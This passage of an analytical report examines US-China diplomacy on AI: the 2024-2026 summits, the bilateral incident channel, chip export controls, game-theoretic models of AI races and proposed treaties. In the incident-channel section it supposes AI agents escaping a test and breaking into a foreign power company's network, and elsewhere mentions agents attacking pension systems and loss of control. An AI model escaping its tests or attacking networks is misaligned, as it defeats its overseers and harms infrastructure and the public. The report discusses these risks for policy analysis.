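| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments, in nearly matching texts |
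| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans involved in major military actions, and "joint guardrails" | Trump and his treasury secretary |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained that China was misusing AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a diplomat responsible for North America, complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

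The talks probably stalled because Washington would not relax its chip export controls in return for a conversation about safety, and Beijing had little reason to discuss the dangers of its models with a government that was trying to hold back their development. The American election that November also left little time to try again.

Biden and Xi made more progress on a narrower subject, the control of nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024 they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use these weapons, and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently. The commitment doesn't cover the information behind that decision. A president with a few minutes to judge whether missiles are coming depends on warning systems, and AI could filter what he sees. The United States, Britain and France had promised more in 2022, when they said that humans would stay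 involved in actions critical to informing such a decision as well as carrying it out. But neither Biden nor Xi is known to have wanted a machine to launch missiles, so both could make their promise easily and without inspectors.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later Guo Jiakun of China's Foreign Ministry said that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would start a formal dialogue on governing it, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

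Specialists were unsure how valuable this was. An analysis from a centre at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and said the summit had put the subject into a more pragmatic framework. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, was more guarded and referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. The Geneva talks had already shown that an agreement to talk achieves little if the two delegations come to discuss different things.

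### The two texts from Washington

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the communication channel for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials the weekend before, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump did not seem to want much from the talks. He posted beforehand that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control.

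The White House published its account late on 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. China's Foreign Ministry published a list of eight points on 26 September, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) prints in English.

| Subject | White House | China |
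|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
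| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name for the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement on the list |

The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly negotiated them together. Trump has since said that Xi likes the term "super intelligence", but Chinese official texts in English still used "AI" in November. For now the two terms mean the same thing, but their meanings could diverge. If a future American official used "super intelligence" in the researchers' narrower sense, no "SI incident" would yet have happened, and there would be nothing to report through the channel.

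Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so the two governments count some earlier conversation as the first. The Korea Times thought the American line referred to the meeting Trump and Xi were planning for November in Shenzhen. If that meeting counts as the next exchange, the governments could keep their promise without any experts meeting.

The Chinese list ends with a promise that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither the list nor the reports on it link the memorandum to AI, but a communication line between commanders might do more than the incident channel to stop a military AI system's mistake from leading to a battle.

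### What the incident channel would have to do

Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other. A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow is a better model than their 1963 hotline, the Cold War "red telephone" to which he says some people have compared the channel. Under the agreement, each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war, so officials in both capitals knew what they had to report. Trump and Xi have not published anything similar for AI.

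Suppose that an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into the network of a Chinese power company. Investigators in China would see an attack coming from American servers and might take it for an operation by the US military. A quick message from Washington could stop them from retaliating, but only if several things went right:

1. The company would have to notice what its agents had done and tell US officials, which federal law does not generally require.
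2. The officials would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report to Beijing.
3. They would need to know whom to contact, and several Chinese bodies have a claim to the subject.
4. Chinese officials would have to believe them, although a government that had ordered the attack would send exactly the same message.

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the first step alone would have taken nine days. The last step is the hardest. American officials could make the message more credible by handing over the agents' records, but those records would also show how the agents got in.

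A channel for warnings also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to cut contacts when relations are bad, which is when a warning about an out-of-control AI system would matter most.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

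Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The accounts of what they said about AI, from the Chinese government, Bessent and Trump, do not match.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government put on its website, attributes only to Xi the statement that the two countries "should" keep AI under human control. Xinhua does not mention military decisions or report that Trump said anything about AI. It does report that the two sides agreed to write an action plan for their relationship, which might cover AI.

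Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

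Bessent's wordings amount to different promises. Many warships carry guns that crews can set to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule about "any" military decision would forbid that setting, but a rule about launching major operations would allow it. The second rule would also let a commander approve an operation once and leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also raises the question of whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every strike. It adds that the presidents may have agreed on rules or may only have expressed a shared attitude.

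If Bessent is right, the understanding covers major military actions, including any nuclear launch, and so goes well beyond Lima, which was only about nuclear weapons. Including nuclear launches matters because the public text of Trump's June memorandum on military AI does not mention nuclear weapons. Xinhua's silence does not mean that Bessent invented the agreement. Chinese diplomats had urged caution with military AI at the United Nations two months earlier, so Xi had no obvious reason to refuse. Bessent may, however, have turned a general remark about human control into a specific commitment.

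The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC on the day of the meeting, although headlines such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) suggest that it comes from an agreement. BigGo quotes him as saying that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". In the Reuters version, which HuffPost's Greek edition carries in translation, he said more loosely that having guardrails, at least on a minimum basis, was a good thing. Asked what the minimum was, he said that they had not got into definitions. The phrase is therefore Trump's description of the conversation, and neither government has published a text that uses it.

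Trump went a little further at the White House the next day. He said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but he gave no date and did not say what the guardrails would cover, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He had also told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any attempt to control or stifle the technology.

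Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a joint declaration in Shenzhen. It repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises talks on reducing nuclear risks. The passages that Global Times reports do not mention AI.

### What is missing

None of the published texts limits the development of AI. The two governments have not agreed on a size of training run, a capability or a speed of self-improvement that either country should avoid, even temporarily.

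The two countries also have no shared threshold for when a model is dangerous. The United States has its classified cyber test, and China's standards committee has its five-level scale. If a Chinese laboratory built a model that could disable a power grid, officials in the two countries might disagree about whether to treat it as an incident, a product or a weapon.

The two governments have not published any way to verify their promise to keep humans in charge of military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither had explained how human oversight would work. The promise would be unusually hard to check. A missile silo is visible from space, but a drone that waits for a human's approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight.

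The public also has no account of how the incident channel works, and it is unclear whether anyone has used it. Individual warnings may need to stay secret, but the governments could still say who is responsible for the channel and what kinds of incident it covers.

### Chip controls alongside the talks

The United States restricts the computing power available to Chinese developers while it talks to China about safety. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to China. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced one that Chinese buyers could get with a licence. He saw few orders for it, because Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

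A rule about chip shipments to China doesn't stop a Chinese developer from renting time on chips in a data centre in another country, sending its data there over the internet and downloading the finished model. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued interim rules that restrict this remote access. The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal* says the aim is to prevent China from training frontier models. The rules will probably work only as well as data centre operators can identify their customers, since a Chinese company might rent through a subsidiary or a middleman.

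Beijing warned of countermeasures against new US technology restrictions. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed them. China had some grounds to object to the timing. Under the 2025 trade truce between Trump and Xi, Washington agreed to hold off new technology restrictions in exchange for a steady supply of Chinese critical minerals, The Business Times reports. American officials reply that the minerals have not arrived in the expected quantities. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the things that could test it.

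Trump has not settled on a view of the controls. He said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but added that the Chinese would then make their own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured sales, KJZZ reports, and Bessent has been more hawkish. Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of the controls, resigned as head of Nvidia in November over a relationship with a Chinese executive whom US intelligence reportedly believed to be a spy. Trump played down the suspicion.

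The controls let Washington slow Chinese developers without Beijing's consent, so American officials have less reason to offer anything in exchange for a joint limit. They also give Chinese officials grounds to suspect that American talk of safety is another way of keeping China behind. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want the two countries to manage the risks together while Washington kept its technological advantage. Bessent said something similar on CNBC: American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

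Keeping AI safety and chip access separate is probably wise for now, since mixing them was a major reason the Geneva talks failed. But it also means Washington gives up a possible bargain. Access to better chips is one of the few things it could offer Beijing in exchange for a serious safety commitment, and that offer will become less attractive as Chinese chips improve.

### How much are the talks worth?

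There is a good case that the talks are mostly symbolic. In CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, AFP's reporters described Xi's visit to Washington as "marked more by pomp than substance", and KJZZ judged that the Asian trip in November had mainly produced agreements to keep talking. The history supports this view, since the governments have announced an AI dialogue three times since 2023, but the only round of technical talks they clearly held was in Geneva.

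Other observers think the relationship needs small, dull mechanisms. Analysts told CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the September summit mattered because it set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, argued similarly in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thượng đỉnh Mỹ* that crisis mechanisms and contacts between working-level officials would make stability less dependent on the two leaders' friendship. This seems the best reading of the September agreement, because two governments can warn each other about an accident without agreeing on the probability of extinction or giving up their places in the AI race.

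The most hopeful view is that the talks will lead to something larger. Some analysts quoted in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) expect the AI channel to matter more in the long run than the tariff truce. Trump also shifted within two months from wanting to leave the technology "exactly where it is" to promising joint guardrails. But George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that leaders who want to build trust may start with something easy, by which he meant farm trade. He put AI and chip controls among the contentious subjects, so on his account AI safety would have to wait until farm trade had built some trust.

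The promises from Shenzhen are weaker evidence of progress than those from Washington. Both governments published the Washington promises in nearly the same words in September, so either can accuse the other of breaking them. Xi has not publicly confirmed the military understanding or the joint guardrails from Shenzhen, and Trump's officials could redefine both.

As of 4 December 2026, Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Two useful results would be a named official at each end of the incident channel and a sentence on military AI that both governments publish. But the trade truce expires 26 days after the summit closes, so tariffs, chips and rare earths may take up most of the leaders' time.

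## Can governments that disagree about the danger still make a binding agreement?

Governments that disagree about the danger can make a binding agreement if each expects to do better by joining than by staying out, even if their reasons differ. A government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely may still accept a limit on AI development if that is the only way to stop a rival from racing ahead. No court can force the United States or China to keep a promise, so an agreement between them binds only as long as each would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Checking compliance is therefore at least as important as persuading the sceptics.

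### A two-state example

In this example with invented numbers, two equally strong states each choose whether to race towards very powerful AI or hold back. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Racing can also cause a catastrophe in which each state loses 1,000, with probability q if one state races and r if both do. A state that believes q is 1% therefore expects 100 minus 10, or 90, from racing alone.

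Each state makes its own estimates of q and r:

| | Sceptic (q 1%, r 2%) | Middle state (q 6%, r 9%) | Worried state (q 10%, r 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Both race | 30 | −40 | −150 |
| Only its rival races | −10 | −60 | −100 |
| Best choice if the rival holds back | Race | Hold back | Hold back |
| Best choice if the rival races | Race | Race | Hold back |

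The sceptic always races, the worried state always holds back, and the middle state copies its rival. If the rival holds back, a state gains by racing only when it thinks q is below 5%. If the rival races, the state can avoid only the risk it would add itself, so it races whenever it thinks r is less than 5 percentage points above q.

Now suppose the two states sign an agreement to hold back, which gives each of them 50. If the sceptic's rival would otherwise race, the sceptic would get 30 without the agreement, so it gains 20 by signing. If the rival is worried and would hold back anyway, the sceptic would get 90 without the agreement, so it loses 40 by signing. The sceptic therefore has a reason to sign only if its rival would otherwise race, and it can sign without changing its mind about the danger.

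This is awkward for worried governments, because announcing that they would never take the risk gives a sceptic less reason to bargain with them. But they can offer market access, chipmaking equipment or technology in return for restraint. By its own estimates, the worried state gains 150 if the sceptic holds back, while the sceptic loses only 40, so compensation worth anything between those amounts would leave both better off. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a similar bargain, in which the country that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. It finds that such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. One drawback is that compensation rewards governments for threatening to race.

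### Why Washington talks to Beijing

Trump's government fits the sceptic's role reasonably well. It expects China to race, and has opened an AI dialogue with it. A promise from European governments to hold back would matter little to Trump's government, because Europe has few frontier developers.

The race argument is a good reason not to slow down alone, but in this example it also supports a joint limit. A sceptical government gains from the limit because its rival would otherwise race.

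The example explains less about what the two governments have agreed. They have set up a channel for warning each other of incidents, whereas a sceptic facing a determined rival should want a joint limit. America's lead may be one reason Trump does not want one. If Washington expected to take 75 of the 100 in an open race, racing against China would be worth 55 to it, more than the 50 it would get by signing. The choice of partner also has simpler explanations, since two nuclear-armed rivals that already bargain over trade would probably want a crisis line whatever they thought of AI.

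### What the example leaves out

A sceptic whose estimate of q rose from 1% to 4% would behave as before, but at 6% it might start copying its rival. Incidents could therefore change a government's statements years before they change its actions. Governments can also hide their beliefs, and a worried government that wants a sceptic to sign has a reason to act unconcerned.

States might not share the losses equally either. If AI agents broke into one country's pension system, the damage would fall mainly on that country. Suppose a state accepts the worried state's probabilities, 10% and 20%, but expects a catastrophe to cost it only 200. Racing alone is then worth 80 to it. If its rival races, racing too is worth 10 and holding back is worth −20. It would always race. A government can therefore take the warnings seriously and still act like a sceptic if it expects most of the harm to fall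 on other people.

The example also assumes that each state can see whether the other is keeping to the agreement. A sceptic that raced in secret while its rival held back would get 90 instead of 50. If the rival found out in time and started racing too, the sceptic would get 30. The sceptic therefore gains by cheating unless the chance of timely discovery is more than two in three. The middle state would get only 40 by cheating successfully, so it has no reason to try. Governments that believe less in the danger therefore need closer monitoring by the others.

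*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building checks into AI chips, makes a similar calculation. In one case, cheating would look rational to a government only if it put its odds of winning the race by cheating at three to one or better. The paper sets aside governments that see little danger, reasoning that they would not be interested in an agreement. That seems too quick, because a sceptical government can have good reasons to sign and is the party most likely to cheat afterwards.

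### Would agreeing about the danger be enough?

Researchers who have modelled AI races in more detail find that shared knowledge of the danger does not necessarily stop one. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Their model works like this:

1. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
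2. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
3. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. A number called enmity measures how much each team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In this model, a team that takes slightly less care is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they choose a safety level of μ/(e × n), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams, e is enmity, and μ is the range over which capability can vary. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same enmity and μ, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team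 case removes the danger. Every team already knows the odds exactly, so better information about the danger would not help, but less hostility or fewer competitors would.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that even an enormous danger will not stop a race that has already begun. A catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser alike, so it does not affect the choice between racing and waiting. The two-state example gives the same result if r equals q. Even if both were 50%, a state facing a racing rival would do 50 better by racing, because holding back would not make the world safer. Tan expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings for the same reason.

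But the result depends on what each state expects of the other. With q and r both at 50%, a state whose rival was holding back would get 50 by holding back too and −400 by racing. Two such states would stay out of a race as long as each trusted the other to do so. Tan contrasts this analysis with a 2025 study from RAND, an American research organisation, which covers the period before a race starts and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of coming first. So an agreement can work by changing what governments expect of each other, even if they learn nothing new about AI, but this is much harder once they are sure that everyone is racing.

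*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) agrees with RAND. It assumes that racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, then varies how much harm the catastrophe would do and how far one state is ahead of the other. Both states pause out of self-interest if the harm is great enough, and both race if it is small. In between, in some cases both would pause if they trusted each other, and in others the leader pauses while the country behind races to catch up, which is what American officials fear. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

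Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause becomes easier when states are unsure whether superintelligence can be built at all. So it matters what a government is sceptical about. One that thinks of AI as an ordinary technology gives up little by promising not to build a superintelligence, while one that expects an enormous prize and a small danger gives up a lot. Trump's statements are closer to the second position.

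They are less convincing when they argue that a pause is becoming more likely because people see greater danger in AI. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, but governments would decide whether to pause, and public opinion has had little visible effect on Washington's policy so far.

Tan's remedy of sharing the prize could work without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose that whoever raced alone had to hand 45 of its 100 to the other state. If its rival held back, the sceptic would get 45 by racing and 50 by holding back too. If its rival raced, the sceptic would get 30 by racing and 35 by holding back. It would therefore hold back in either case. But a state with a decisive lead might refuse to hand over the share. Sharing access to models during the race is easier to check, and India and many poorer countries also want it.

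### Can inspection make a race worse?

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with full enmity and a wider range of capabilities (μ = 2), their formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows anything about capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that sees a rival close behind takes less care over safety to stay ahead.

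Under any treaty that relies on inspection, inspectors find out how close the competitors are. If the treaty then collapsed, the race that followed could be more dangerous than if there had been no inspections.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that states knowing each other's capabilities makes a race more dangerous mainly when a small lead almost guarantees victory. They add luck to the model, so the better team is likely but not certain to win. When luck matters a lot, this knowledge makes the race safer, because a state that learns it is far behind competes less. In the case they plot, public knowledge of capabilities increases the danger only once a lead worth a fifth of the whole range of safety choices gives about a 77% chance of winning.

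Two historical cases suggest that accurate information about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. An accurate count might have calmed the Americans. But when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, nobody could doubt the achievement, and the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

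Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that states are more careful while success is uncertain and take more risks as it seems closer. American, German and Soviet physicists openly published important findings on nuclear fission before the war, and the Americans began to hide theirs once a bomb looked achievable. If AI follows the same pattern, inspection will be safer and easier to negotiate before governments believe they are close to a decisive lead. Trump already talks as if the race will be decisive.

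### What a treaty limiting AI would contain

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

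- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOPs. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- Intelligence agencies and police find existing AI chips, and the coalition tracks new ones from the factory.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors have continuing physical access at first, until chips can report reliably on their own use.
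- Governments prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or would help people evade the checks. They enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers.
- Members use export controls and sanctions against countries that stay outside, and disrupt their projects if necessary.

The upper limit is very low, at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the EU still allows training above its threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOPs, so the treaty would have prohibited its training. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because better methods get more out of the same computation every year.

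Inspectors could probably check AI chips more easily than research. A large training run needs thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that better algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. A limit on computation would then only delay the problem, and governments would have to keep lowering the limit or monitor more and more computers.

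Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not exist. They include a staged version that builds up to the full treaty. A government that doubts the danger might still gain from a joint limit on the largest models, but the proposal also restricts research and much smaller clusters of chips. Governments that are already very worried would accept these extra restrictions much more readily.

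### How beliefs shape the terms and the way out

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers when the limits should end, which most proposals neglect. He assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the computation used for training, and considers how their beliefs would affect what they wanted next.

Governments that strongly believe in the danger would accept more intrusive checks and give up more sovereignty. Nuclear weapons are an example. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and governments later accepted unprecedented inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments that expect large benefits from AI would care most that the conditions for relaxing a limit on AI accurately reflected the danger, so that they did not wait longer than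 necessary.

Finke recommends a first period of five years, during which a new organisation would work out what would make it safe to relax the limit. The members would have to approve these conditions themselves, because he expects some to believe in the danger more than others and does not want one side's view to prevail automatically. If they could not agree on the organisation's proposals, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre.

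In the two-state example, leaving openly under a withdrawal clause is much less tempting than cheating in secret. A sceptic that leaves openly gives its rival time to start racing too, so it ends up with 30, less than if it had stayed. This deterrent works only if the rival can restart within the notice period. A government that had closed its data centres and dispersed its researchers could not do so in four months. Members might therefore insist on keeping their laboratories ready, which would make the agreement easier to sign but also easier to abandon.

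Past treaty withdrawals are not encouraging. Finke notes that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice, and that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. He also found that none of the comparable treaties he surveyed defines when its purpose has been achieved.

His terms depend on the large assumption that the signatories already regard AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. He argues that states willing to negotiate a limit would probably believe this, but the two-state example shows why a government that doubts it might still negotiate. That government would probably want a shorter first period and easier withdrawal, and the others would have to decide whether a weak agreement that included it was better than a strong one without it.

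### Two precedents

#### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would control the raw materials for atomic bombs and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States, which had the only atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

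After Hiroshima, the dispute had little to do with how dangerous atomic bombs were. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers attribute the plan's failure to the start of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One group concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The two sides did not reach an agreement, despite their shared fear, because the terms would have left one of them ahead.

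AI has this problem too. The United States leads, and Chinese state newspapers have described Amodei's plan for a slower pace much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. In both cases, verification would also require inspectors to enter the places each government most wants to keep secret.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in several ways, though. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, whereas the Soviet Union was four years behind when it tested its first bomb. A freeze would therefore leave China at less of a disadvantage, but a government that expects to catch up within a year may also see little reason to accept one. Private companies build frontier models and sell them to millions of customers, so a treaty on AI would affect many more businesses than one on bombs. Nothing AI has done so far has shocked governments as Hiroshima did. Hatz reports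 that the bomb made some very ambitious proposals politically respectable for a few years after the war. The attack on Hugging Face has so far led to a hotline and some voluntary promises.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. According to one study in Hatz's review, it became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China could find a similar common interest in keeping the most dangerous AI models away from terrorists and criminals, even if neither accepts that it might lose control of its own models.

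#### The Montreal Protocol

The treaties that protect the ozone layer are a better precedent for agreement while the risk is in dispute. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not require cuts. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. By then scientists had discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but had not settled what caused it. Some officials in the Reagan administration opposed the Montreal agreement, and several European governments were reluctant. The Vienna Convention now has 198 parties.

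Several features of the Montreal Protocol made it easier to join, although it is hard to say how much each contributed:

- Few companies made CFCs, and chemists were already developing substitutes.
- Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to sign cost a country customers and supplies.
- Poorer countries had ten more years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay.
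- Governments reviewed the science regularly and could tighten the limits without writing a new treaty.

In terms of the two-state example, the trade rule lowered the reward for refusing to hold back, and the fund paid reluctant governments to take part. Neither required persuading anyone that the danger was real.

AI resembles this case in that experts disagree about the danger, the harm would cross borders, a few companies make the most capable models, and poorer countries want help in return for accepting rules. Members could also refuse to supply advanced chips to countries that stayed outside the agreement, which could have some of the same effect as the trade rule.

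But a company that gave up CFCs could sell a different refrigerant, whereas nobody has a safe substitute that does the same work as a frontier model. Governments also didn't think that the country with the most CFCs would dominate the world. Finke points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly steady, while AI is improving very fast. He would therefore impose limits at the start and leave the conditions for relaxing them until later, the reverse of the order used for ozone. That makes sense if the danger is close, but it removes the feature of the Vienna Convention that suited doubtful governments best, which was that it asked them to commit to little while the evidence came in.

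### Which commitments need the least shared belief?

Governments have options between a full treaty and no agreement. Even a government that completely doubts the danger could accept some commitments, while others require governments either to truly fear the danger or to have very good ways of checking a rival's compliance.

| Commitment | What governments need to agree on | How they could check |
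|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of serious incidents | An accident could look like an attack | Each government compares the warnings with intrusions on its own networks, and the AI agents' records support the explanation |
| Test models by common methods | Dangerous abilities are worth measuring | Both run the same test on the same model and compare results |
| Ban particular uses, such as making biological weapons | The use is unacceptable, however likely it is | Testers try to get the banned help from models |
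| Have outsiders assess models before release | A company can misjudge its own product | Assessors get access to unreleased models |
| Give notice of very large training runs | Surprise makes a crisis more likely | Chip records, electricity use and visits to data centres |
| Limit or delay training | The danger outweighs the gain, or the rival would otherwise race | Continuous monitoring of chips, and some check on research |

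The incident channel between Washington and Beijing suggests that governments can agree to warn each other while sharing very few beliefs about the danger. A government could break its promise to warn by staying silent, but the victim might trace the attack anyway, and the silence would make an accident look deliberate. So each government has some reason to keep the promise even without inspections.

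Common testing is a little more demanding. Governments can agree on methods without revealing results, and they can practise on open-weight models. Comparing results for their best models would be much more sensitive, since it would show how far apart those models were.

Governments might also be able to do joint safety research before they can agree on any limits. Rendall and colleagues think this research could succeed even if other initiatives fail, and that it would make whoever builds superintelligence more likely to know how to control it. Joint research needs little verification, because each side can see what it receives. But according to Hatz's review, American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety depended on trust, and the more complex the technology, the more sensitive information each side risked giving away.

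Governments could ban the use of AI to make biological weapons without agreeing about loss of control, and nearly all of them have already renounced the weapons. But testers can check only the models they can reach, and a state could break the ban with a secret one. Outside assessment before release, part of Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact, has the same problem. To protect their companies' secrets, governments might rely on each other's testing institutes instead of admitting foreign assessors.

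Requiring governments to notify each other of large training runs is probably the most useful intermediate step. This wouldn't limit training, so a government that doubts the danger would give up only some secrecy. But governments would have to keep track of chips and let others verify the records, and the same system could later support a limit. The risk, which Armstrong and colleagues identified, is that governments that know exactly what their rivals are training may speed up.

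Limits on training also need many more participants than a hotline, which two governments can run by themselves. A limit fails if one capable country ignores it, and Rendall and colleagues note that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may decide the outcome. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 40%.

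### Agreeing on a trigger

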